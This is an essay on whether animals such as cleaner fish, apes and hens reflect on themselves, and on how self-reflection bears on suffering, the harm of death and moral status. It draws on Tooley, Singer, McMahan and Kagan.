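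A fish might still pass the mark test just by noticing that its reflection moves when it does. To rule this out, the researchers used photographs. *Cleaner fish recognize self in a mirror via self-face recognition like humans* reports that ten out of ten fish first passed the ordinary mark test. Kohda, Sogawa and Bshary (2025), in *On the mirror test and the evolutionary origin of self-awareness in vertebrates*, report that the fish then attacked photographs of strangers but not of themselves. When the researchers combined one fish's head with another's body, whether the fish attacked depended on the face. Unmarked fish also scraped their throats after seeing a photograph of themselves with a brown mark on the throat, but not after seeing one of a marked stranger. A fish that merely thought of its reflection as a familiar neighbour would have no reason to scrape itself.

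By a 2025 count, 37 of 38 fish had passed the mirror test when given a brown mark and a large mirror. That is a higher pass rate than any ape's, though the studies come from one laboratory in Osaka.

The newest experiment is less convincing than it looks. Sogawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Rapid self-recognition ability in the cleaner fish*, marked nine fish that had never seen a mirror. Six scraped their throats within two hours of seeing one, each after it had stopped testing how the reflection moved. The researchers infer that the fish must have had a sense of self before they saw a mirror. But in a similar experiment in the 2022 study, five of nine inexperienced fish scraped, and several of the same researchers wrote then that such results could count for or against self-recognition. They had expected fish that recognised themselves to need some experience with mirrors first.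 Now they treat fast scraping as a sign of self-recognition, so it is hard to say what result would have counted against self-recognition.

It is also unclear which kind of self-awareness the photographs are evidence of. The psychologist Alain Morin separates public self-awareness, which concerns how one looks and behaves, from private self-awareness, which concerns one's emotions, sensations and goals. Kohda and colleagues credit the wrasse with the private kind, on the grounds that it must have a mental image of its own face. But other animals can see that face, so by Morin's definition a mental image of it seems to belong with the public kind. Kohda and colleagues agree that recognising oneself does not imply being able to think about one's own thoughts. In humans, too, self-recognition can be separate from understanding minds, since some people with brain damage can no longer recognise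 themselves in a mirror but still understand other people's minds.

### Knowing what others know

Social self-awareness, in the strict sense, requires seeing others as having minds of their own. In a standard test for children, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves the marble to a box. A child who understands that Sally now has a false belief will say she will look in the basket. Researchers have adapted the test for apes by watching where they look, with partial and disputed success. Scrub jays change how they hide food when other birds can see them, and chimpanzees, baboons and some other monkeys seem to take account of what others can see.

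Critics say these animals may only have learned how others behave, for instance that food hidden in front of a watching bird tends to disappear. Defenders answer that a single ability to understand other minds explains all the results more simply than a long list of learned rules. Even if the defenders are right, a jay could know what another jay has seen without having thought about its own experience. Animals may also fail because the task is strange to them. Human three-year-olds usually fail the question about Sally, although they can certainly think about themselves.

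### Declining hard questions

Tests of metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking, come closest to testing self-reflection. A quiz contestant who passes on a question has presumably noticed that she doesn't know the answer. Browning and Veit describe a similar test in which rhesus monkeys judged visual patterns on a computer. A right answer earned food and a wrong one delayed the next question. The monkeys could also pass, which brought neither food nor a delay, and they passed more often as the patterns became harder to judge. Dolphins did the same in a comparable test, and their responses resembled those of human volunteers.

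A monkey could learn to avoid patterns that have often been followed by a delay, just as it would learn to avoid a feeder that is usually empty, without noticing anything about its own mind. Researchers have designed stricter tests to rule out such explanations. Rats passed a simple metacognition test in 2007 but failed a stricter one by the same researchers in 2012, so they may have passed the first without metacognition. By 2009, great apes and macaques had done well on every version that researchers had tried with them.

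Macaques do well on tests of introspection although they fail the mark test of mirror self-recognition. So an animal's failure to recognise its reflection is poor evidence that it can't introspect, and it would be rash to infer that wrasse can introspect from their success with mirrors.

Even an animal that passes the strict tests may be responding to its own hesitation without having any idea of not knowing. The tests also concern knowledge, so they don't show whether a monkey ever thinks about being hungry or in pain. Failure is hard to interpret too, because the animal may not understand the rules or may prefer gambling on an answer to safely skipping the trial.

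### Remembering what, where and when

An animal's ability to recall its own past might be evidence that it has a person's sense of lasting through time. Psychologists distinguish semantic memory, which is for facts, from episodic memory, in which one relives an event. Since an animal can't say whether it is reliving anything, they test whether it knows what happened, where and when. For example, a bird that has hidden both food that spoils and food that keeps should stop looking for the first kind once that food has had time to rot.

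Scrub jays remember what they hid, where they hid it and when. There is similar evidence for rats, dolphins and cuttlefish. Researchers call this ability "episodic-like" because it may not involve consciously reliving the event. Most people know where and when they were born, and what happened, but nobody remembers it. A jay might similarly know where its food is and when it was hidden, without any sense of itself as the one that hid it.

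An animal that really relived its past would have some awareness of itself over time, though it might never think about its own thoughts. An animal could fail the test and still have this awareness, because it might remember an event vividly but forget when it happened.

### Planning

Planning might show that an animal thinks of itself as having a future. Researchers looking for planning have to exclude innate behaviour, which may include squirrels burying nuts in autumn, and behaviour reinforced by past rewards. Eurasian jays hide food they are likely to need later, even when they want something else more at the time. Chimpanzees carry their best tools with them to use later, and Sumatran orangutans give long calls that indicate their direction of travel at least a day ahead.

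Crows, capuchin monkeys, cleaner wrasses and cuttlefish will pass up food they can see to get a better reward later. This takes self-control, but an animal could learn that waiting is rewarded without picturing itself at the later meal. Browning and Veit suggest that such simple planning is so widespread that it may have little to do with personhood. The apes' behaviour is better evidence, although a chimpanzee might carry a good tool from habit. The jays plan impressively for food, but an animal that plans well for one need may have no general idea of its future. An animal that makes no plans may still be aware of itself in the present.

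### How far self-reflection extends

Outside humans, the evidence for self-reflection is strongest for great apes and macaques, because they have done well on the stricter tests of metacognition. Dolphins are also a plausible case, but their evidence comes from a simpler test. For birds, fish and cuttlefish, the results concern the body, other animals, memory or planning, and an animal could produce all of them without thinking about its own mind. *Primitive Self-consciousness and Avian Cognition* (Lamey, 2012) argues that chickens probably have a primitive self-consciousness, including a basic ability to conceive of themselves through time. Even if this is right, a hen may never have thought about her hunger as a state she is in.

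None of these tests could detect the modest self-reflection that DeGrazia attributes to most animals with bodily self-awareness. Noticing that its leg hurts would not help an animal in front of a mirror or a computer screen. This kind of self-reflection may be common, but the case for it rests on DeGrazia's argument, not on experiments.

An animal that fails these tests may still feel pain. Babies fail the mark test until they are about 18 months old, and some people with Alzheimer's disease can no longer recognise themselves, but hardly anyone doubts that both can feel pain. Rats failed the stricter metacognition test, yet when they learn to avoid a painful place, they depend on the brain region that seems to make pain unpleasant in people.

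The rats failed a test of whether they knew what they knew. The researchers did not test whether the rats were aware of their pain, so the failure doesn't show that they feel none, even if higher-order theorists are right that an animal must be able to represent its own mental states to feel anything.

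## How self-reflection changes suffering and the harm of death

If a hen could think about her hunger, her life might be better or worse. Even if her interests counted as much as her keeper's, the two would suffer in different ways and lose different things by dying.

### Suffering that involves a view of oneself

Suppose the hen and her keeper each break a bone. Both are in pain, but the keeper may also dread surgery, feel ashamed of her carelessness and despair of ever running the farm again. She can dread surgery only if she can picture herself in pain later. Her shame depends on seeing herself as others might, and her despair depends on thinking about her own future and finding nothing good in it.

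People can also grieve for a future they are about to lose. Rakover (2019), in *Animals Suffer Too*, gives the example of a cancer patient who suffers both from the illness and from knowing that it is incurable. *Animals May Experience Pain More Intensely Than Humans* (2018) quotes a smaller example from Dennett, in which somebody steps on your toe during a musical performance. Your toe hurts no more than it would on a bus, but you suffer more because the performance is ruined. Dennett thinks such thoughts are part of the suffering and don't just accompany it.

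Browning and Veit list boredom, loneliness, shame, guilt and hopelessness as emotions that probably occur only in self-aware animals. This is plausible for shame and guilt, but less so for boredom and loneliness. A hen alone in a bare shed might find the monotony unpleasant or the absence of other hens distressing without thinking of herself as bored or lonely.

Browning and Veit point out that an animal's ability to recognise another's suffering may add to its own. Researchers have reported possible signs of empathy in chimpanzees, macaques and rats. A rat could be upset by another rat's distress without reflecting on its own, so this kind of suffering may be more widespread than shame or grief over one's future.

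Fear is even more widespread. In a 1975 experiment, Rakover gave rats shocks in one box while a light was on. He then put each rat in a second box with a hatch open to the first, turned on the light in the first box, and gave the rat gradually stronger shocks in the second. The rats stayed there until the shocks reached about 23 per cent of the strength of the original ones, then went back into the first box. For example, a rat that had received shocks of 2 milliamps in the first box went back into it at about 0.46 milliamps.

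A rat will accept some pain to stay away from a place where it has suffered worse pain. Its fear is a burden in addition to the pain. But the light was on while the rat was choosing, so the experiment doesn't show that rats worry about tomorrow's shocks when the light is off. Similarly, a hen on short rations might become agitated when she sees an empty trough, but that wouldn't show that she dreads going hungry next month.

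### How thinking changes the intensity of pain

Many people who need a painful medical or dental procedure would rather have it now than later. The waiting itself seems to be unpleasant, since they would otherwise have little reason to hurry. In experiments, people are less eager to bring a pain forward when researchers present the outcome as a relief. How people think about a coming pain therefore affects how much they mind waiting for it.

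Thought can also make a present pain worse. Rakover describes a man who believes the pain in his leg is a sign of a malignant tumour. The same pain would trouble him much less if he thought he had pulled a muscle.

Sahar Akhtar argues in *Animal Pain and Welfare* (2012) that lacking awareness of oneself and of past and future can make a given pain worse for an animal than for a human, contrary to the common view that it makes pain less bad. She reasons that people can make a pain less intense by remembering, expecting it to end and attending to other things. They can also weigh their interests over time and accept a pain for the sake of a later benefit. Akhtar limits part of this claim to moderate pains, for which it is most plausible.

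*Animals May Experience Pain More Intensely Than Humans* reports several examples. An injection from a doctor feels different from a stranger's stab with the same needle, because the patient knows there is a good reason for the injection. Someone with a headache can remember how long earlier headaches lasted and take comfort in expecting this one to end. Someone in extreme pain may find some relief in knowing that death would end it. An animal with no sense of time can't do any of this. The philosopher Bernard Rollin says of animals in pain that "there is no horizon; they are their pain". Thomson (1990), in *The Realm of Rights*, also thinks that, other things being equal, causing an animal pain is worse than causing an adult human pain. She says adults can think past a pain to what lies beyond it, but animals and human babies can't.

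The same reasoning applies to hunger. Someone who fasts until sunset knows why she is hungry and when she will eat. The hen may learn to expect the keeper at a certain hour, but she can't understand that she is getting less food because feed is expensive, or that she will get more after the harvest.

Akhtar's two reasons support different conclusions. If hope and distraction make a pain less intense, the hen's pain may feel worse than the keeper's. But accepting a pain for the sake of a later benefit need not change how it feels. A marathon runner's blisters may hurt as much as anyone else's, even if she thinks they are worth it. When a vet sets the hen's wing, the hen also benefits later, although she doesn't know it. Because she can't weigh the pain against the benefit, she can't choose the treatment or take comfort in it, but it can still be good for her.

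The contrast between animals and people is also less sharp than Akhtar's examples suggest. Hermit crabs tolerate stronger shocks to keep a better shell, so an animal's other interests can affect how it responds to harm. Rakover argues that animals have the memories and expectations that learning requires. Being unable to hope that a pain will end also keeps an animal from despairing that it won't.

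The biologist Richard Dawkins has suggested another reason pain might be worse for some animals. Pain teaches an animal not to repeat a mistake, so a slow learner might need a stronger pain to learn the same lesson. This is possible but speculative, and evolution might instead have made slow learners remember mild pains for longer.

Reflection can ease one part of an experience and still make the whole worse, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a hen and her keeper each have a bone set, which takes ten minutes. The hen's pain is 6 on a scale of 10, so if we multiply intensity by minutes, her total is 60. The keeper trusts her doctor, so her pain is only 4 and her total is 40. But if she spent the three hours beforehand in mild dread, at an intensity of 1, that adds 180, for a total of 220. If both then ached for a week, and the keeper knew that her ache would pass, the hen's total could again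 be higher. Simple multiplication may be the wrong way to combine intensity and time, and Rakover thinks we have no way to compare the suffering that thought produces in people and animals. So we have no good basis for a general rule that the same injury is worse for a being that reflects, or for one that doesn't.

### Tooley on wanting to go on living

The harm in a painless death must be something other than pain. The philosopher Michael Tooley begins by comparing killing with torture. Most adults would rather be tortured for an hour than killed, yet most people think it far worse to torture a newborn kitten for an hour than to kill it painlessly.

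Tooley (1972), in *Abortion and Infanticide*, explains the difference by what he calls the self-consciousness requirement. A being has a serious right to life only if it has the concept of a self that continues through time as the subject of experiences, and believes that it is such a self. He argues for this in four steps:

1. To say that a being has a right to something means, roughly, that if the being wants it, others have a duty not to take it away. So a being can only have a right to what it is capable of wanting.
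2. The right to life is the right to go on existing as a subject of experiences. If someone reprogrammed your brain with a different person's memories, beliefs and character, your body would survive, but the act would still destroy you.
3. A being can want something only if it has the concepts needed to think of it.
4. So a being that has no concept of itself as a continuing subject can't want to go on existing as one, and has no right to do so.

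A kitten can want a sensation to stop without having any idea of itself, so it can have a right not to be tortured. If hens also have such wants but no idea of themselves, a keeper could wrong a hen by starving her but would not violate a right to life by killing her painlessly.

Tooley saw that people keep their rights when they are asleep, suicidally depressed or indoctrinated. He therefore allowed that a being can have a right to what it would want if it were not in such a condition. *Self-consciousness and moral status* objects that even this ties rights too closely to wants, because a stubborn four-year-old has a right to an education whether or not he wants one. It also objects that being able to want something, such as a weekend in Oslo, doesn't give others a duty to leave it available. This second objection is weaker, because Tooley claims only that a being must be able to want something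 before its wanting can create a duty.

A more basic difficulty for Tooley is that beings have interests in things they can't conceive of. The hen, for example, has an interest in avoiding a disease unfamiliar to her. If that interest gives the keeper a reason not to infect her, Tooley needs to explain why an interest in a good future can't give the keeper a reason not to kill her.

Tooley's requirement might also protect more animals than he first suggests. He doesn't think that having a concept requires language, and he worries that adult cats, dogs and polar bears might have a right to life. He uses "person" to mean any being with that right, and says that our everyday treatment of animals may amount to murdering "innocent persons". If Lamey is right that chickens have a basic ability to conceive of themselves through time, the same worry might apply to hens.

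### Singer on replacing one animal with another

The writer Leslie Stephen argued in 1896 that the pig has a stronger interest than anyone in the demand for bacon, because without it there would be no pigs. Singer (2011), in *Taking Life*, calls this the replaceability argument. Suppose a keeper painlessly kills a contented hen and raises an equally contented one that would not otherwise have existed. The second hen's pleasure makes up for the pleasure the first one loses, so the total stays the same. Utilitarians who want the greatest total happiness, including that of beings we could bring into existence, must accept the argument in principle.

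Singer suggests that self-aware beings with preferences about their own future may not be replaceable. Someone who wants to finish her studies, have children or go on living loses something when she dies, and the birth of another person doesn't make up for it. A merely conscious being has no such preferences. When it falls asleep, it expects nothing, and when it wakes, it has no awareness of having existed before. Singer argues that if someone killed it in its sleep and replaced it with another, this would be no different from its own point of view than falling asleep and waking up.

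The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected that this exception is inconsistent. He argued that if we should satisfy as many preferences as possible, we could make up for a person's thwarted wish to live by creating someone else and satisfying their wishes. Singer answers that creating a preference and then satisfying it isn't good in itself. We don't make ourselves thirsty just because there is plenty of water. He compares an unsatisfied preference to a debt, and satisfying it only cancels the debt.

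Singer recognises a problem with this reply. Nobody satisfies every preference, so the reply implies that even a very happy life would leave a small debt, and that it would have been better if none of us had been born. If we give up the comparison with debt to avoid this conclusion, we need another answer to Hart.

*Self-consciousness and moral status* raises a different problem, which is that a preference about the future need not be about one's own future. A salmon has an interest in getting upstream even if it has no idea of itself. If a broody hen wants her eggs to hatch, killing her thwarts that desire even if she never thinks about herself. Also, old people may have fewer plans than young people, but that doesn't make killing them less bad.

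Singer no longer draws a sharp line between the two kinds of being. In a comment published by the National Humanities Center (2011), he accepts that animals differ by degrees in their ability to anticipate the future, and says our judgments about killing should reflect this. He mentions studies of scrub jays and a video of a goose that seems to know what is coming. The replaceability argument also assumes that the animal killed and its replacement both have pleasant lives, so it does not justify killing and replacing hens that spend their lives hungry.

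### Death as the loss of a good future

Tooley and Singer both connect the importance of death to what a being wants or can want. On the deprivation account, death harms a being by taking away future life that would have been good for it, whether or not it ever thought about that future. A hen that would have had several good years loses them by dying. On this account, Bentham was wrong to say that animals are none the worse for being dead.

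Harman (2011), in *The Moral Significance of Animal Pain and Animal Death*, uses two human cases to argue that death can be bad for an animal that has no plans. One woman is so depressed that she has no plans or hopes and wants to die, but her family is about to get her treatment, and she would recover. Another woman enjoys her life but lives entirely in the moment, with no wishes about the future. Death would be bad for both women, although it wouldn't frustrate any plans.

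Harman argues that if causing an animal severe pain is wrong unless something justifies it, then so is painlessly killing a healthy animal in its prime. Her examples are dogs, cats, cows and pigs, and including hens takes a further step. Someone could reply that a painless death only deprives the animal of a benefit, which isn't a harm, just as you don't harm an acquaintance if you write her a cheque as a gift and then tear it up. But Harman points out that making someone deaf also takes away only a benefit, and it certainly harms them. Physically interfering with a being so that it loses something good is normally a way of harming it.

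In *The Comparative Badness for Animals of Suffering and Death*, Jeff McMahan (2015) gives another reason not to ignore lost happiness. If animals' suffering mattered but their happiness didn't, there would be a presumption against letting any animal live, however happy it was likely to be, because every animal is at risk of suffering, and few people accept that conclusion.

A being that reflects on its future can lose more than these good experiences. Browning and Veit say that persons also want a future for its own sake, and death thwarts that desire and the plans that go with it. On the deprivation account, this makes death worse for them, but death can also harm beings without such desires.

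### McMahan's discount

The simple version of the deprivation account measures the harm of death by the amount of good life lost, so it implies that the worst time to die is right after beginning to exist. If we begin to exist at conception, the worst death is that of a newly fertilised egg, which is hard to believe.

McMahan avoids this result by also considering how closely the being would have been psychologically connected to its later self. These connections include memories of the present, and intentions and desires about the future. When they are weak, he discounts the lost future. He thinks most animals live mostly in the present, so he counts even a long and pleasant future as a small loss when they die. He doesn't discount the pain an animal feels now, because no gap in time separates it from that pain.

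This example compares the deaths of a hen and a person. All the figures are invented except the hen's lifespan. According to McMahan, chickens can live for about eight years, so a hen that dies at one loses seven. The person dies at 30 instead of 80. A good year counts as 1 unit for the hen and 4 for the person, whose year may include friendship, work and other goods that a hen's lacks. After the discount, each year the person loses counts at 80 per cent of its value. The first year the hen loses counts at 20 per cent, the second at 10 per cent, the third at 5 per cent and so on, halving each time.

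| | Years lost | Units per good year | Loss on the simple deprivation account | Loss with McMahan's discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hen, aged 1 | 7 | 1 | 7 | about 0.4 |
| Person, aged 30 | 50 | 4 | 200 | 160 |

The person loses about 29 times as much as the hen on the simple account, and about 400 times as much with the discount, which reduces the hen's loss to the value of about five good months. If she were 20 per cent connected to all seven years, her loss would be 1.4 units, and if she lived wholly in the present, it would be zero. Nobody has measured how strongly a hen is connected to her own future, so we can't yet use the theory to calculate her loss.

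Harman objects to McMahan's discount with the case of Tommy, a sick horse. Without surgery, he will live comfortably for five years, then suffer horribly for several months and die. With surgery, he will have two weeks of less severe pain and then 15 healthy years. Vets should clearly be allowed to operate. But Harman argues that McMahan's view can't explain why they should, because on that view Tommy has a strong interest in avoiding pain now and none in anything that will happen five years from now.

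McMahan replies that the interests Tommy will have later count too. Tommy will be alive in five years whether or not he has the surgery, and he will then have a strong interest in not being in agony. This is a good reply in Tommy's case, but McMahan admits that it doesn't work when the choice is between dying now and living on. In one example, an animal will die painlessly unless someone saves it. If saved, it will have a few happy days, five years that are neither good nor bad, and then weeks of intense suffering. Its present interest in the happy days is strong and its present interest in avoiding the distant suffering is weak, so the discount seems to favour saving it, which looks wrong.

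McMahan responds by comparing the survival of an animal that has no connection to its future with the creation of a new animal. Many people think that we have a reason not to create a being whose life would be bad, but no reason to create one just because its life would be good. If the same holds for survival, we have a reason not to save the animal in the example. But we would then also have no reason to keep an unconnected animal alive just because its life would go well. McMahan also considers a weaker principle, on which we would have some reason to keep it alive.

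*The Badness of Death* (2024), which defends McMahan against several counterexamples, identifies two of his central assumptions. One is that our reason to care about our own future isn't simply that it will be ours. The other is that mental connections are part of what gives us that reason. Someone who thinks it is enough that next year's hen would be the same hen will see no reason to discount the harm of her death.

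### Infants

All of these views except the simple deprivation account seem to make a newborn's death matter much less than most people think. Tooley accepts this. He thinks a newborn has no more idea of a continuing self than a newborn kitten does, so it has no right to life, and he suggests permitting infanticide for a period such as a week after birth. He regards the usual horror at infanticide as a taboo rather than an argument.

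Tooley also argues that a baby's potential to develop a human mind doesn't make killing it seriously wrong. Suppose a chemical could give a kitten a human mind as it grew up. It wouldn't be seriously wrong to kill a newborn kitten instead of injecting it. Tooley thinks it would then be no worse to kill a kitten that had been injected by accident, if its mind had not yet changed. This conclusion depends on his principle that stopping such a process is morally the same as not starting it. People who think that harming is worse than failing to help will reject this principle, so they need not agree with him about babies.

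Singer challenges the replaceability argument by imagining parents who have each child cloned to supply organs later. Scientists alter the clones so that their minds never develop beyond infancy. The clones live happily and die painlessly, and the money from their organs pays for new clones. If contented hens are replaceable, these humans seem to be replaceable too, unless we favour them just because they are human. Singer is applying the species-overlap argument to killing. He directs it at people who defend eating meat, but his own exception for self-aware beings wouldn't protect the clones either.

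McMahan's discount has a milder result. *Stacking time relative interests* (2019) explains that a newborn has a slight connection to its adult self, so death harms it at least slightly. With the figures above, a newborn who would have lived to 80 loses 320 units on the simple account, more than the 30-year-old loses. If its connection to the future is as weak as the hen's, the discount reduces this to about 1.6 units, a hundredth of the adult's loss. Many people would accept that death is worse for a ten-year-old than for a one-month-old, and Harman grants that this is plausible, but a hundredfold difference between a baby and an adult is much harder to accept.

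McMahan can say that injuring a baby is still very serious, because the adult it becomes will have to live with the injury. He can also point to the parents' grief. But neither point applies to a baby who dies with nobody to mourn it.

Most people's judgment about that baby favours the simple deprivation account. Anyone who thinks the baby loses a great deal by dying, even though it has no plans and hardly any connection to its later self, can't dismiss the hen's death just because she never thinks about next year. They can still say that she loses far less, because she has fewer years ahead and they contain fewer kinds of good.

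## Whether self-reflection gives a being higher moral status

The keeper will often have more to lose than her hen, and that alone can explain why we should help her first. Whether she also has a higher moral status depends on what we should do when both have the same amount at stake. McMahan (2021), in *Suffering and Moral Status*, looks for such a case in his worst physical pain, which came from kidney stones. Much of the time the pain was so extreme that he couldn't think or reflect. He thinks a dog or a chimpanzee could suffer in almost exactly the same way. Suppose a stranger can relieve his pain or the animal's, but not both.

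Pain usually does more harm to a person than to an animal. While it lasts, she can't work, talk to friends or follow a thought, and an animal has fewer such activities to lose. Suffering can also do damage for decades afterwards, as sexual abuse in childhood sometimes does. These are good reasons to help the person, but they concern the effects of the pain, not her moral status.

McMahan imagines that he and an animal are both in pain and that a stranger can relieve only one of them. He thinks the stranger ought to choose him, partly because the pain deprives him of more than it deprives the animal of, and partly because people may favour one another. But if the stranger tossed a coin and the animal won, McMahan doubts that he could honestly complain that the stranger had ignored his higher status. This is notable because he believes that moral status comes in degrees.

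### Three ways to weigh the same pain

Under Singer's principle of equal consideration, the coin toss is fair because equal pains get equal weight. In *For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics*, the philosopher Shelly Kagan calls such views unitarianism because they recognise only one moral status, which people and animals share. Unitarians may be utilitarians or defenders of rights.

Kagan defends a hierarchy in which animals count for their own sake but count less than people do, and some animals count less than others. McMahan explains that on this view a being's status works as a multiplier. If a person's multiplier is 1 and an animal's is one half, ten units of suffering make things worse by 10 when the person has them and by 5 when the animal does.

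McMahan proposed a two-tier view in 2002. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on moral status, this view holds that we should treat beings of lower status in whatever way produces the most overall good, counting their own good in the total. It forbids killing a being with full status, even when doing so would produce the most good. A two-tier view can therefore give a hen's pain the same weight as a person's while protecting only the person from being sacrificed.

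Suppose a hen faces 100 units of suffering and its keeper faces 60. On the graded view, the hen counts for half as much as a person. All these numbers are invented, and the example assumes that the protection covers severe pain as well as killing.

| The vet's choice | Equal consideration | Graded hierarchy | Two tiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who should get the only dose of painkiller? | The hen (100 against 60) | The keeper (60 against 50) | The hen (100 against 60) |
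| May the vet cause the keeper 60 to spare the hen 100? | Yes (100 against 60) | No (60 against 50) | No, because the keeper's protection overrides the total |
| May the vet cause the hen 100 to spare the keeper 60? | No (100 against 60) | Yes (60 against 50) | No (100 against 60) |

The table uses the utilitarian form of equal consideration and applies Kagan's multiplier by itself. Kagan also considers giving animals weaker versions of people's rights, which might make it wrong for the vet to hurt the hen for so small a gain.

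The results for the graded hierarchy depend heavily on the multiplier. If a hen counted for more than 0.6 of a person, she would get the painkiller. Five hens facing 100 units of pain each would count for 250, so on the multiplier alone the vet could cause the keeper 60 to spare them. Enough hens can always outweigh a person whose pain only has a larger multiplier. The two-tier view would still forbid the vet to harm the keeper, because its protection holds against any ordinary total.

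On all three views, it is wrong for the keeper to starve her hen to save a few coins. Kagan calls our present treatment of animals "a moral horror of unspeakable proportions" and says that nothing in his theory excuses it. Allegri (2021) argues in *Unitarianism or Hierarchical Approach for Moral Status?* that the choice between equal and graded status matters less in practice than it seems. That is true of cruelty for trivial gains, but the views lead to different conclusions when the interests on each side are close, as they may be in medical research.

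### Kagan's reasons for counting animals less

Kagan's basic argument is that the features that give a being moral consideration come in degrees, and that a being with more of them should count for more unless something prevents it. According to *All Animals are Equal, but Some More than Others?* (Brouwer and van der Deijl, 2020), Kagan takes these features to be the capacities for well-being and for agency, which means having preferences and acting on them. Self-reflection would presumably raise a being's status by making its agency more developed, since a being that can reflect on itself can ask which of its desires are worth acting on.

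A unitarian can accept that these features come in degrees and still reject the conclusion. Someone who can have deep friendships has more to lose than a hen, and equal consideration already counts that loss. Kagan must also claim that this person's headache counts for more than an equally bad pain in the hen. In *Non-human moral status*, Shepherd distinguishes two ways thought might raise a being's status. It might do so only by enriching the being's experience, or directly, by allowing the being to have such things as knowledge and close relationships. Neither possibility makes it obvious why a pain that interferes with none of these goods should count for more.

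According to Brouwer and van der Deijl, Kagan's central argument starts from the common view that a benefit matters more if it goes to someone who is badly off. Most animals have lower levels of well-being than most people, so if animals had equal status, people would have to devote almost all their efforts to them. Kagan finds this unacceptable, and giving animals a lower status reduces the demand. Brouwer and van der Deijl think a unitarian can resist this argument, and there is good reason to, because the same principle requires rich people to do far more for the poorest people than they do now, yet nobody concludes that the poor have a lower moral status. If these demands are too great, we could limit how much morality requires of anyone.

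Kagan also appeals to a direct judgement. When a person and an animal have the same amount of well-being at stake, he is inclined to think it would be better to help the person. Many readers will agree, but perhaps for different reasons. Some may doubt that the animal really has as much at stake. Others may feel they owe more to members of their own community, which is a reason based on relationships, not status. Others may discount the animal because its mind is simpler, or just because it isn't human.

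We could separate the last two reasons by asking about a chimpanzee with a more developed mind than the human's. People who still chose the human would be favouring their own species, whatever they said about intelligence. But even a unanimous answer wouldn't show that an animal's pain matters less, just as the ancient Greeks' acceptance of slavery didn't show that slaves mattered less. People who eat animals also have an interest in ranking them low. Evidence of bias wouldn't refute the hierarchy, since people can believe something true for bad reasons, but it would remove the support that Kagan's theory gets from common opinion, and he relies on that support a good deal.

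### Pain in a being with no past or future

To argue for a difference in status, McMahan imagines an "unconnected individual" that can feel pleasure and pain but has no memories, desires, intentions, hopes or fears. Nothing in its mind links it to its past or future. McMahan thinks it is replaceable in Singer's sense, meaning that nothing would be lost if an exactly similar creature took its place. He concludes that it does not itself matter.

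Some philosophers hold that a being's well-being matters only because the being itself matters. On their view, this creature's agony would not matter, and McMahan thinks that can't be right. Its pain is bad, and we have a reason to stop it for the creature's own sake, as we never do with a plant. He says the creature has moral standing but not moral status. More commonly, the two terms mean the same thing, so the creature has moral status too.

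Suppose that a person and an unconnected individual suffer equally. McMahan finds it hard to believe that we have no stronger reason to spare the person. We seem to have two reasons to spare her, one because her suffering is bad and the other because it is happening to somebody who matters. He suggests that the second might multiply the first. If the unconnected individual's suffering is 100 and the person's is 90, and her status doubles the weight of her suffering, the reason to help her has a strength of 180 and is the stronger one.

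This calculation differs from Kagan's only in its starting point. McMahan gives the unconnected individual a multiplier of 1 and people a higher one, so nobody's suffering counts for less than its full badness. McMahan acknowledges that Kagan could change his scale to do the same. Doubling the weight of a person's pain gives the same comparisons as halving the weight of an animal's, although it sounds kinder.

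Judgments about the creature may not apply to real animals. It has no desires, so it can't want its pain to stop. On Carruthers's 1999 account of pain, the pain wouldn't harm it at all, and someone who finds that account plausible may discount the creature's pain for this reason rather than because of its moral status. Hens are different from the creature, since the lame chickens that learned which feed contained a painkiller must have remembered something from one meal to the next.

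McMahan therefore needs another argument to show that an ordinary animal's pain counts for less, and he begins with killing. A 20-year-old will die without a transplant. Surgeons could take an organ from a young pig with ten good years ahead of it, or from a man who has only days to live and refuses consent. The pig would lose more by dying, but McMahan thinks the surgeons should kill it because the man has higher status. He then argues that reasons not to kill aren't fundamentally different from reasons not to cause suffering, so if higher status strengthens the reasons not to kill someone, it should also strengthen the reasons not to hurt them.

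The example doesn't clearly support a general multiplier, because the man has refused. He can think about his remaining days and decide that he wants them, and the surgeons would be overruling that decision. The pig can struggle, but it can't make a decision about its life as a whole. Self-reflection may therefore give a being an additional claim to have its decisions respected, without making its pains matter more. The two-tier view fits this better than a multiplier does. McMahan ends by leaning towards the view that an animal's suffering matters somewhat less than a person's, though he finds it hard to believe that it could matter much less, and he admits to an "uncomfortable sense" that much remains unexplained.

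### Thresholds and sliding scales

If self-reflection raises moral status, we have to say how much of it a being needs. On a threshold account, all beings with the capacity have the same status, however well or often they use it. On a scalar account, a being with more of the capacity has a higher status.

The two-tier view needs a threshold, because a being either has the stronger protection or lacks it. A small difference between two minds can therefore make a large difference to their status. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with the capacity to value things, which means judging them good and not merely preferring them. A being that can recognise a single value on rare occasions hardly differs mentally from one that can only have preferences, but if the capacity to value gives full status, the first has it and the second may have far less or none. If we scored self-reflection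 from 0 to 100 and put the threshold at 50, surgeons would be allowed to take the organs of an ape that scored 49 to save several lives, but not those of one that scored 51.

Ordinary human development raises the same difficulty. McMahan points out that each of us once had a simpler mind than any normal adult mammal, and there was no particular week in which we passed from an animal's status to a person's. Our ancestors' minds also changed gradually. Defenders of thresholds can add lower ones, such as feeling pain and having preferences, so that a being just below the highest threshold still has considerable protection. This makes each drop in status smaller but creates more points at which a slight difference in minds changes a being's status.

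On a scalar account, moral status varies gradually with the capacity for self-reflection. But human adults also differ in how well they reflect on themselves, so the account implies that more reflective adults have a stronger right not to be killed, which hardly anyone accepts. McMahan, who favours a gradual view of animals' moral status, concedes that a fully gradual view is incompatible with common ideals of human equality, and he leaves the problem unsolved.

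Kagan has two answers to the objection that if mental capacities determine moral status, some people will have higher status than others. The first is that the differences between ordinary people are tiny compared with the difference between a person and a fly, so we can ignore them. This mostly satisfies him, but he knows that many people want real equality. For them, he suggests judging moral rules by how well they would work for people as we are. We can't measure a being's mind every time we meet one, and we would make many mistakes if we tried to sort animals into dozens of levels. The best rules would therefore recognise only a few levels, perhaps four to six, and all ordinary human adults would share one.

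As an illustration, Kagan puts great apes, dolphins, whales and squid on the level below persons. Dogs, pigs and parrots come next, then rabbits, cows and squirrels. The hen would join most other birds, fish and reptiles on the fourth level, above insects and spiders. He says he knows too little about animals' abilities to insist on the details. The evidence about self-awareness makes it hard to defend putting squid beside great apes, and researchers have found only a moderate case that squid feel pain.

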